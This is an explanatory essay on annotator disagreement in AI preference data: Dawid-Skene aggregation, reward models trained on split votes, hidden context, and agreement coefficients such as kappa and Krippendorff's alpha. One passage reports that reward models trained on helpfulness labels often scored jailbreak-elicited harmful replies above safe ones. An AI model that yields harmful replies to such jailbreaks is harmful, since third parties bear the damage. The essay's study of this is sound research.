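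Dawid and Skene's method works well when true labels exist. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), researchers simulated three, five or seven votes on each product's category. The method recovered the correct category six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did. Its lead fell to about three points when none of the simulated annotators was adversarial.

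The padlock pairs have no true label of this kind. Suppose the 60 percent and the 40 percent are two firm camps whose members also label many uncontroversial pairs. Most panels favour the answer, so the method treats answering as correct and counts each vote for refusal as an error. It might end up rating the first camp 90 percent accurate and the second 60 percent. In a simplified version, someone with accuracy $a$ gets a weight of

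$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Annotators who favor answering get a weight of 2.2 and those who favor refusing get 0.4, so one supporter of answering outvotes two refusers. Only the 64 pairs with three refusers keep a refusal label, which gives the 94 percent in the table. If every annotator instead chose the answer six times in ten, they would all get about the same weight and the result would be close to a majority vote.

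*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar effect in the DICES safety ratings. Dawid and Skene's method gave more than 99 percent confidence to a single label for 98 percent of the 350 conversations, even though raters had often disagreed. According to the fitted model, raters recognised a truly safe conversation only 50 to 61 percent of the time. Kohli's explanation is that the method treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

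Kohli also found that raw votes from ten raters matched the full panel's vote shares much more closely than the method's output did. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison was bound to favour raw votes, because the method is designed to recover a true answer rather than a spread of opinion. Whether the method is appropriate depends on whether the developer thinks the question has a true answer.

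### What reward models learn from split votes

In principle, a reward model trained on every label can learn how annotators were divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, once with majority labels and once with all labels. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted probability of the preferred reply was 79 percent for the model trained on majority labels and 67 percent for the model trained on all labels.

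The model trained on all labels was less confident in general than the one trained on majority labels, but it had not learned which pairs divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score differences identified the most divisive pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The all-labels model scored 0.44 and the majority-label model 0.46. Both models favoured one reply about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs people agreed on.

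Training a reward model on all the labels may still help when that model is used to train a chatbot. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared a reward model trained on vote shares with one trained on majority labels. Neither was consistently more accurate on benchmarks, but the chatbot trained with the majority-label model soon got worse because it learned to exploit that model's errors. The chatbot trained with the vote-share model did not deteriorate in the same way.

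Three to five votes per pair may be too few to learn which pairs are contested. Kohli studied this on a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with 100 judgements per item. Models trained on vote shares identified contested items better than models trained on majority labels. With three judgements per item, the models gained only about half of this improvement. With 20, they gained about 89 percent of it, although ten were enough to match the overall vote shares closely.

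### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, her mood and the instruction she was following.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain ten. Mentioning it helps by 1.2 units on average, but replies that mention it win only 20 percent of comparisons and score 1.4 lower than replies that leave it out. A comparison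 shows which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also proved that, in an idealised setting where annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by how often it beats the others. This can produce surprising results if we add a third reply, a curt refusal with no explanation, to the padlock example. Suppose 60 percent of people rank the answer first, the polite refusal second and the curt refusal third. The other 40 percent rank the polite refusal first, the curt refusal second and the answer third.

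The answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each refusal. The polite refusal wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the answer and all of its comparisons with the curt refusal, an average of 70 percent. It therefore gets the highest score, although 60 percent of people prefer the answer to it. Someone who understood the scoring rule could help the answer win by falsely claiming to prefer the curt refusal to the polite one. A developer can also change which of two replies scores higher by changing which other replies annotators compare them with.

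Mixing labels for helpfulness and harmlessness also creates hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness labels in Anthropic's public dataset, on the harmlessness labels, and on both. They then tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply above a safe one 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25 percent for the model trained on both.

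They then trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. When they judged replies by the bottom end of that range, one such model scored the harmful reply higher in 13 percent of cases instead of 32 percent, and it was no less accurate about helpfulness. Using the bottom end is also a rule for settling disagreement, because it adopts the least favourable view of each reply. If the range for the padlock answer reflected the refusers' objections, this rule could let 40 percent of annotators overrule the other 60 percent.

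### Predicting the whole spread of opinion

Several teams have since built models that predict how judgements will vary. Zhang and colleagues' best model scored 0.65 at identifying divisive pairs in HelpSteer2, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.48 to 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. It would still misjudge many pairs.

Comparisons don't show how widely opinions of each reply vary. Suppose the padlock answer's average score is 0.36 higher than the refusal's, and individual scores for each reply have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow normal distributions, about 60 percent of people prefer the answer. The share is the same if the gap is 3.6 and both standard deviations are 10. Fang and colleagues proved that projects can determine the scale by also recording whether each reply passes two quality thresholds, such as "at least acceptable" and "good". Their reward models became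 more accurate with such labels. However, the labels came from other AI models, whose judgement may account for some of the gain.

In the newest test, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predicted scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. The model uses diffusion, a method better known from image generators, to generate 32 possible scores for each reply. It can therefore represent opinion with several peaks, for instance when half the raters love a reply and half hate it. For helpfulness, its predictions were closer to the actual ratings than a single score or one fixed distribution used for every reply. For correctness, the fixed distribution was slightly better on two of three measures.

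The model predicted separate peaks for 63 percent of the replies that had received both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 38 percent of the replies whose ratings were within one point of each other. Separate peaks are therefore weak evidence of a real dispute. The spread was more useful, as a warning that the model might be wrong. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30 percent of harmlessness comparisons about which the model was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose from 74 to 79 percent.

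Model annotators can also learn to predict vote shares. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to estimate what share of people would prefer each reply. The best version's typical error was about 28 percentage points, so it could mistake a 60/40 split for near-unanimity. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence did almost as well, with an error of about 29 points. A single language model playing randomly chosen personas stood in for the people, so the study does not show how well the method would predict human opinion.

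### Does a chatbot need a single answer?

There is a good case for settling disagreement before training. The user with the ladder will either get instructions for opening the padlock or not, and a partial explanation would not help her. A chatbot that applies one policy also treats people with the same request alike. When a question has a correct answer, preserving wrong votes only makes the chatbot less accurate.

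However, a developer can keep the split in the dataset and make the choice later. Li and colleagues point out that anyone with a predicted share can still turn it into a verdict by setting a threshold. A developer could publish a rule that the chatbot answers ordinary requests if at least half of annotators favour answering, but answers requests that could harm a third party only if at least 80 percent do. The chatbot would refuse the padlock request, and outsiders could see why and argue for a different threshold. The developer could also change the threshold without collecting new labels, which it can't do if it kept only majority verdicts.

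A threshold is also more stable than a veto when the number of annotators changes. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever anyone thinks complying is unsafe. If all the refusers in the padlock example think so, then with three annotators this policy refuses 78 percent of the pairs, the same as the strict adjudicator. With ten annotators, it refuses more than 99 percent, although the pool's opinion is the same.

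The developer can sometimes avoid training the chatbot to take a single view. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several reward models that split in the same proportions as the annotators. In the padlock example, six out of ten reward models would favour the answer. The developer would use each reward model to train a separate version of the chatbot, and could then show users replies from several versions, let them choose a version, or pick one at random for each request.

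These options suit some disagreements better than others. Users can choose between long and short replies without affecting anyone else, and random variation is welcome in stories. Letting users choose works badly for the padlock request because the neighbour gets no say. Random choice also works badly, because a user who asked three times would have a 94 percent chance of getting the instructions at least once. The developer still has to set a policy for requests like this, but it can do so openly if it has kept the individual votes.

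## How agreement between annotators is calculated

A developer that keeps individual votes can also calculate how much its annotators agree. Published agreement figures for preference data are hard to compare because they come from different formulas, different pairs of people, and data at different stages of cleaning. For one set of labels discussed below, changing only the formula moves the score from −0.11 to 0.76.

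### From percentages to kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) gives two reasons why these percentages can't be compared across projects.

The agreement rate depends partly on the number of options. People who choose at random agree half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, reports that researchers and hired annotators agreed on the best of four summaries 46 percent of the time. That is above chance for four options, though it would be below chance for two.

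Annotators can also agree often by chance when one label is much more common than the other. If 95 percent of items get one label and 5 percent get the other, two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

Most agreement coefficients correct for chance with the same formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it. If all four options were equally popular, $A_e$ would be 0.25 and the 46 percent would become (0.46 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.28. Agreement of 64 percent on an evenly split two-way choice gives the same result.

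### Two cases with 80 percent agreement

Suppose two annotators label 100 replies as harmful or harmless and agree on 80 of them.

| | Even labels | Uneven labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "harmful" | 40 | 0 |
| Both choose "harmless" | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first chooses "harmful" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second chooses "harmful" | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
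| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 replies and each calls 50 harmful, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If they still agree on 80 but each calls only 10 harmful, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11. Kappa is negative in the second case because the annotators didn't call any of the same replies harmful, whereas chance would produce one such match on average.

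Some statisticians call it a paradox that kappa can be so low when agreement is high. Artstein and Poesio defend the result. Someone who marked every reply harmless without reading it would agree with either annotator 90 percent of the time, so agreement on the common label is weak evidence that people can tell harmful replies from harmless ones. When one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. If these two had agreed on five of the ten replies each marked harmful, kappa would have been 0.44.

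Most labels can be correct even when kappa is low. The 80 shared "harmless" labels, for example, may all be correct. But the annotators have no common idea of what "harmful" means, which is a serious problem if the developer collected the labels to teach a model to avoid harm.

Some researchers use Gwet's AC1 when labels are uneven. It assumes that annotators guess only occasionally, as *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) notes of AC2, the version for ordered ratings. The formula therefore attributes little agreement to chance when one label dominates. With two labels, the agreement expected by chance is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of "harmful" labels. For the uneven case that is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18)/0.82, or 0.76. *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark for personalised language models, uses AC1 because its two annotators gave mostly high ratings. AC1 avoids penalising annotators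 for rating good material as good, but a score of 0.76 would not show that two annotators had never agreed on a harmful reply.

### What each coefficient treats as chance

| Coefficient | When it applies | What it treats as chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two annotators label every item | Each labels at random, using each label as often as she really did |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several annotators label each item | All label at random, using each label as often as the whole group did |
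| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, missing labels, ordered or unordered labels | Labels land on items at random from the pool of all labels |

For Cohen's kappa, let $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ be the shares of items to which the two annotators give label $k$. Then

$$A_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

With more than two annotators, an item can be partly agreed, so Fleiss' kappa counts pairs of annotators. If $c$ people label item $i$ and $n_{ik}$ of them choose label $k$, the agreement on that item is

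$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{c(c-1)}$$

A two-to-one vote contains one agreeing pair out of three, so it scores 1/3. Observed agreement, $A_o$, is the average of these scores over all items. The agreement expected by chance, $A_e$, is $\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is label $k$'s share of all the labels.

Using individual or group rates rarely makes much difference. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people label 100 items and agree on 70. One uses a particular label 30 times and the other uses it 40 times. Agreement corrected for chance is 0.348 with individual rates and 0.341 with group rates. Artstein and Poesio recommend group rates for testing whether other annotators would produce the same labels under the same protocol, which is usually what a preference project needs to know.

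Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average distance between two labels for the same item and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn from anywhere in the data. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, and alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. For ratings, researchers can use the squared difference, so that a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Weighted kappa can also use squared differences, but it calculates expected disagreement from how often each annotator uses each label, as Cohen's kappa does.

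Researchers don't always choose a coefficient that suits their data. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa on the grounds that, with about 1,000 annotators, the same people seldom labelled the same items. That is closer to a reason for choosing Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't need a fixed pair of annotators.

In preference data, kappa also depends on how the labels are defined. Suppose 90 percent of annotators prefer the refusal for every request in a set about padlocks. Two random annotators then agree 82 percent of the time. If the labels are "answer" and "refusal", chance agreement is also 82 percent and kappa is 0. If the labels are "left reply" and "right reply" and the software shuffles the order, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.64. The 0.64 reflects broad agreement about which reply is better, while the 0 means that annotators agree no more often than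 by chance on which of these requests are exceptions that deserve an answer.

### Published figures for preference data

When annotators choose between two replies in shuffled order, chance agreement is about one half and the formula reduces to $\kappa = 2A_o - 1$. The 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers therefore gives a kappa of 2 × 0.63 − 1, or 0.26. The result hardly changes if annotators choose one position slightly more often than the other. In one dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. Ignoring ties, this imbalance raises chance agreement only from 50 to 50.2 percent.

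The table includes *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project in which annotators compared two summaries. It also includes two Nvidia datasets, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The last column converts agreement percentages to kappa, assuming two options in balanced order.

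| Data | Who was compared with whom | Published figure | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Annotators with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Annotators with researchers, on one subset | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Researchers with each other, on that subset | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors who made the training data, with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Untested contractors with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
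| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowd workers | about 63% | 0.26 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Three raters of finished models' replies | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 | Not convertible |
| MultiPref, 2024 | Annotators with each other, all labels | Weighted kappa of 0.268 | |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Annotators with each other, all labels | Weighted kappa of 0.489 | |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Annotators with each other, after filtering | Weighted kappa of 0.890 | |

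The conversion for InstructGPT is the least certain, because contractors ranked several replies at once and any ties would change the level of chance agreement. Converting Llama 2's AC2 would require the distribution of ratings. The MultiPref figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also calculated 0.389 for HelpSteer2 from the difference between each annotator's scores for the two replies. Nvidia's 0.489 is for preferences that annotators stated directly.

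Anthropic's 0.26 is lower than the 0.54 for OpenAI's summaries, which also compares annotators with researchers. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, kept annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers. OpenAI also left out comparisons in which either side was indifferent. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their 320 examples were unusually hard, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. However, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the dataset excluded pairs in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the 63 percent already omits many close calls.

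*Llama 2* reports agreement for the evaluation of finished models, not for the comparisons used in training. The AC2 was near the bottom of its range when the competing models had similar win rates and near the top when one was clearly better. The difficulty of the pairs can therefore change the coefficient even if the protocol stays the same. Agreement with researchers in the summary project varied similarly, from about 65 percent (a kappa of 0.30) for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to 85 percent (0.70) for the best annotators on the easiest.

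Agreement also varies with topic. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed on 70 percent of comparisons for helpfulness and 86 percent for harmlessness.

Weighted kappa also depends on how widely annotators spread their ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa is 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English. A different vendor's annotators judged the non-English subset, and they used the ends of the scale less. Based on a rough calculation from the published spreads, the average squared gap between two annotators is about 0.9 in both subsets, so most of the difference in kappa seems to come from the narrower range of ratings rather than larger disagreements.

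### How filtering raises the coefficient

For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators rated most pairs from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues calculated weighted kappa at three stages of cleaning.

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| The three most similar for each pair, without the 10% of pairs where those three span more than two points | 0.843 |
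| The same, without the 22% of pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

No annotator changed a rating between the first row and the last. Nvidia's researchers describe removing outliers as an effective way to improve agreement. Removing them does raise the coefficient, but readers can learn little about the annotators from that increase.

Keeping only the most similar labels can raise agreement even when the labels are random. If five annotators each toss a coin to label every pair, at least three of the coins must match, so keeping the three most similar labels produces unanimity on every pair and a kappa of 1. Nvidia's longer scale and smaller panels weaken this effect, but it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.489 to 0.843 comes from removing careless ratings and how much would have occurred with random ones.

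Removing an annotator can also raise measured agreement. Suppose annotators' choices are split evenly between the two options, so chance agreement is 50 percent. If two annotators agree with each other on 90 percent of pairs and a third agrees with each of them on 60 percent, average agreement is 70 percent and kappa is 0.40. Removing the third annotator raises kappa to 0.80, whether she was careless or had different values.

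Removing pairs of responses that are close in quality can raise kappa even if the annotators stay the same. Suppose annotators agree on 90 percent of 60 clear pairs and 55 percent of 40 close ones. Overall agreement is 76 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.52 if chance agreement is 50 percent. Without the close pairs, kappa rises to 0.80.

Agreement also depends on whether ties are counted. *Style Over Substance* (2023) discusses a finding by Zheng and colleagues that language models and crowd workers agreed about 80 percent of the time when ties and inconsistent judgements were excluded, and about 60 percent when they were included. *Style Over Substance* describes 60 percent as only slightly better than guessing, which seems too harsh. If annotators used "first", "second" and "tie" equally often, chance agreement would be 33 percent and kappa would be 0.40. This kappa is still lower than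 the 0.60 that 80 percent agreement would give with two equally used options.

A project can also filter labels by batch. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, accepted a batch only if agreement in an inspected sample reached 90 percent. High agreement in the accepted data is therefore partly a result of this rule.

HelpSteer3-Preference reports an agreement score of 0.890 after filtering, which Wang and colleagues credit to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering itself. They compare it with 0.878 for the older dataset, but only the 0.890 includes pairs whose average preference rounds to zero. The fairer comparison is probably with 0.843, the older dataset's score with those pairs included.

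Filtering may still be sensible. Nvidia's researchers argue that pairs with an average near zero could add noise to training. But when OpenAI tried filtering its data on summaries, the reward model generally became less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep, and excluding workers with poor agreement did not help. A higher coefficient is therefore not evidence of better training data. Judging a protocol requires the agreement figure for all the labels it produced.

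### Where the thresholds come from

The corpus guide by Boudoua and colleagues calls a kappa of 0.6 acceptable and 0.9 perfect, and recommends at least 0.8. *SHARD* (2026), which asked three crowd workers to compare replies for helpfulness, describes its kappa of 0.48 as "moderate". That is the usual word for values between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Their scale became the best-known convention in medical diagnosis.

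The stricter cutoffs come from content analysis, in which researchers code texts to draw conclusions about them. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested that values above 0.8 were reliable and that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. An influential 1996 paper by Jean Carletta introduced these cutoffs to computational linguistics. Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art". They write that Krippendorff offered the 0.67 cutoff very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

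These thresholds suit tasks in which each item has one correct label. Preferences may really be divided. If a share $p$ of a large pool prefers one reply in every pair, and the order is shuffled, kappa works out as

$$\kappa = (2p-1)^2$$

When annotators split 70/30 on every pair, kappa is 0.16, even if they are all careful and never change their minds. A kappa of 0.67 requires a 91/9 split, and 0.8 requires 95/5. A preference project could meet the usual standard for a corpus only if its annotators were nearly unanimous on most pairs, which would leave it with little data on contested trade-offs.

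The thresholds also assume the conditions Krippendorff asks for, which are at least three annotators working independently under written instructions fixed in advance. Many preference projects revise their guidelines as they go, and InstructGPT's contractors could ask questions in a shared chat room. On the summary project, agreement between OpenAI's researchers rose to about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed, but this doesn't show that other people with the same instructions would reach the same answers.

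How much agreement a reward model needs is also uncertain. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from very noisy labels when the errors had no pattern, but badly from labels with high agreement when the disagreements followed a pattern. If each annotator errs at random on 10 percent of clear pairs, kappa falls to 0.64, but the errors largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, which a shared habit of picking the longer reply would not do. Artstein and Poesio accept the simulations but answer that reliability tests are meant to check that the labels capture something real, not merely something a model can learn.

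Annotators' consistency when they judge the same items twice helps to distinguish dissent from carelessness. It might also be a better benchmark for agreement between annotators than a fixed threshold. If annotators repeat 80 percent of their choices but agree with one another on only 65 percent, much of the gap probably reflects stable differences between them.

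## Whether agreement shows shared values or obedience to the guidelines

When a project reports high agreement, readers usually take it as a sign that the labels are good. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give the reasoning behind this. People who judge texts might record only their own quirks, or they might record properties of the texts on which others could agree too. If they worked independently and still agree, the second explanation looks better. For preference data, the full argument runs like this:

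1. Annotators agree more often than they would by chance.
2. They judged independently.
3. The best explanation is that they all responded to the same thing in the replies.
4. That thing is the value the developer wanted to record, such as harmlessness.

The argument works well for many labelling tasks. For preference data, its later steps are weaker, and the last can fail completely even when the others hold.

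### Beating chance is easy

If two annotators label 10,000 pairs with the replies in random order, 52 percent agreement is four standard errors above the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, but kappa is only 0.04. For this reason, Hayes and Krippendorff consider the comparison with chance irrelevant and ask whether agreement is close enough to perfect. In their example, five people rated how competitive a political challenger looked in 40 newspaper articles. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The true value was almost certainly above 0.70 and probably below 0.80, so the data would pass the common cutoff of 0.70 but fail the other common cutoff of 0.80.

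A project can also revise its rules until agreement is high enough. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, describe researchers who refine their coding until agreement passes an arbitrary threshold, then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them in the analysis. The paper shows that this can produce severely biased estimates. First drafts of guidelines are often bad and need revision. After revising them, a team can measure agreement again on new pairs, with every label included, and if the figure is still high, the annotators really do agree.

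### Independent of each other, but not of the guidelines

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff sets strict conditions for coders to count as independent. They must not discuss the task, they must work only from identical written instructions, and people with ordinary qualifications must be able to replace them. Agreement will be deceptively high if researchers hire close acquaintances, train coders thoroughly without documenting the training, or let coders settle doubts by consensus.

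Projects often break some of these conditions. *AI2D-RST* (2019), which describes a collection of 1,000 annotated primary school science diagrams, reports promising agreement between five annotators. But its expert annotators had helped develop the labelling scheme by discussing examples with one another, and the paper acknowledges that the annotations are probably circular to some degree.

Other projects come closer. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, annotators could not see one another's labels. But all ten had taken part in a pilot round, and the researchers had collected their questions and given everyone the same answers. The researchers also added these answers to the guidelines, so newcomers might be able to reproduce the labels.

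But agreement between coders who work alone isn't enough to show that they share values. Krippendorff wants coders to have identical instructions because he is testing whether those instructions produce the same data when different people use them. The labels therefore have a common cause even if the coders never meet, and the instructions could lead coders with different values to agree.

Agreement can still be informative when annotators follow the same instructions. Radiologists learn from the same textbooks what fractures look like, but they must still examine each patient's scan, so when two of them see a fracture, the patient probably has one. Similarly, annotators instructed to check whether a link works must still find out whether it does. But if the guideline instructs them to prefer refusals whenever someone asks about a lock, it has already determined their choice, and their agreement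 shows little more than that they can recognise such questions.

### Two teams with opposite rules

Suppose a developer recruits two teams from the same pool of people and gives both the same 1,000 pairs of replies to questions about opening a padlock. In each pair, one reply explains how and the other declines, in random order. In its guidelines, the developer tells one team to prefer the explanation and the other to prefer the refusal. Each member follows the team's rule on 95 percent of pairs and makes mistakes on the rest, independently of everyone else.

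Two members of the same team agree if both follow the rule or both slip:

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

Members of different teams agree only if exactly one of them slips:

$$2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

| Who is compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of the explaining team | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Two members of the refusing team | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| One member of each team | 9.5% | −0.81 |
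| Two people drawn at random from both teams combined | 50% | 0 |

Measured separately, each team's kappa passes the usual strict threshold of 0.8. A reward model trained on the explaining team's labels would score the explanation 2.9 higher than the refusal, and one trained on the other team's labels would score it 2.9 lower. A kappa of 0.81 would not show which team's labels were used.

The annotators work alone and agree far beyond chance, and they all respond to whether a reply refuses. Both teams recognise refusals equally well, but their instructions assign opposite values to them. The high kappa is therefore good evidence that annotators can spot a refusal, but it is no evidence about whether refusing is better.

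Agreement also doesn't show what the annotators believe. Suppose 60 percent of each team would privately prefer the explanation. Two members of a team would then agree 52 percent of the time if asked for their own opinions, with a kappa of 0.04. If slips are unrelated to private opinions, the explaining team's labels match the annotators' own views on 59 percent of pairs, and the refusing team's labels do so on 41 percent.

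Real guidelines seldom contradict each other this directly. Röttger's experiment on hateful posts, in which detailed criteria sharply raised agreement, is a milder case with real people. Two companies' rules would probably agree on most requests, but partial overlap makes the problem harder to see. If the two teams' rules match on 900 pairs and conflict on the other 100, members of different teams agree on 82.4 percent of all pairs, and kappa is 0.65. A developer might present that as proof that its labels hardly depend on the guidelines, although the teams follow opposite rules on the 100 contested pairs. Comparisons of two protocols should report agreement on contested pairs separately.

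### Splitting a label into four parts

The two-team example is an extreme case of a general problem. Write a label as +1 if the annotator picks the first reply and −1 if she picks the second. It is then the sum of four parts:

$$\text{label} = \text{item} + \text{protocol on that item} + \text{annotator} + \text{error}$$

- The item effect is how far people lean towards one reply on this pair, averaged over the two protocols.
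- The protocol effect is how far one protocol moves them from that average on this pair.
- The annotator effect is how far one person consistently differs from others under the same protocol.
- Error is whatever would change if she judged the pair again.

Let *I*, *P*, *N* and *E* be the average squared sizes of these parts, which add up to 1. If each position wins half the time, kappa for two annotators is the average product of their labels, which gives three simple results:

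$$\kappa_{\text{same protocol}} = I + P$$

$$\kappa_{\text{different protocols}} = I - P$$

$$\kappa_{\text{same person, asked twice}} = I + P + N$$

The minus sign appears because whatever one protocol adds to the average of the two, the other takes away.

A developer with only one protocol can measure *I* + *P* but can't separate them. Hiring more annotators or labelling more pairs makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't show how much of it comes from the guidelines. To find that out, the developer has to change the protocol.

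Suppose annotators agree on 80 percent of pairs under the same guidelines and 65 percent under different ones, and repeat 90 percent of their own choices. The three kappas are then 0.60, 0.30 and 0.80. Solving the equations gives an item effect of 0.45, a protocol effect of 0.15, an annotator effect of 0.20 and error of 0.20. The protocol accounts for a quarter of the agreement the developer would have reported. For the padlock teams, the item effect is 0, the protocol effect is 0.81 and the rest is error.

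These figures depend on which two protocols the developer compares. If both use the same screen and the same vendor, their effects count towards *I*. So does a preference for long replies if both groups of annotators share it. A large item effect means that some pattern in the preferences persisted when the guidelines changed, but that pattern could still be a preference for long replies.

### Reliability as a ceiling

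Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability. *Stability* means that a coder gives the same answers when repeating the task, *replicability* means that other coders following the same instructions give the same answers, and *accuracy* means that the answers match a trusted standard. Accuracy is the strongest, but trusted standards are rare, so researchers usually test replicability. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, quote Krippendorff's view that reliability is "only a prerequisite to validity".

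A short calculation shows why it is a prerequisite. Take a large pool of annotators who use the same protocol, with the replies in random order. However one defines the right answers, the average annotator can match them on at most this share of pairs:

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

Label accuracy can be at most 70 percent with a kappa of 0.16, and at most 95 percent with a kappa of 0.81. Low agreement therefore guarantees that many individual labels are wrong, if there are right answers. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, since the refusing team's labels match one standard 95 percent of the time and the opposite standard 5 percent of the time.

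The limit applies to single labels. Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority vote can still recover correct answers when agreement is low, provided annotators are right more often than not and make their errors independently.

Baden and colleagues go further and dispute that validity requires agreement. They argue that some disagreement is valid because it recurs when other coders repeat the work and reflects a real property of the text. A text may give too little information, like the request from the user who never says whether her neighbour would mind. It may have several meanings at once, as irony often does. Or two categories may fit equally well, so one annotator labels a wrong drug dose "inaccurate" and another labels it "harmful". Researchers usually respond by narrowing the instructions until coders agree, which Baden and colleagues say risks gaining reliability "at the cost of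 validity".

They write about ambiguity in texts and explicitly set aside how different audiences react. The same reasoning seems to apply to clashes of values, though this extends their idea. If 60 percent of the public would explain how to open the padlock, the shares from two random panels of 100 people will usually be within about seven points of each other, even though kappa within each panel is only about 0.04. The share is therefore a fairly reliable measure of opinion, which a project would lose if it rejected the panel's work because the individual labels are unreliable as verdicts and kappa is low.

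### When the guidelines define what they measure

In *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics*, Riezler (2014) uses a seesaw to show how measurement can become circular. According to the law of the lever, a seesaw balances when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides. Testing this with two children requires weighing them. If the only scales available are beam balances, which rely on the same law, the test assumes what it is supposed to check. A spring scale solves the problem because it works on a different principle.

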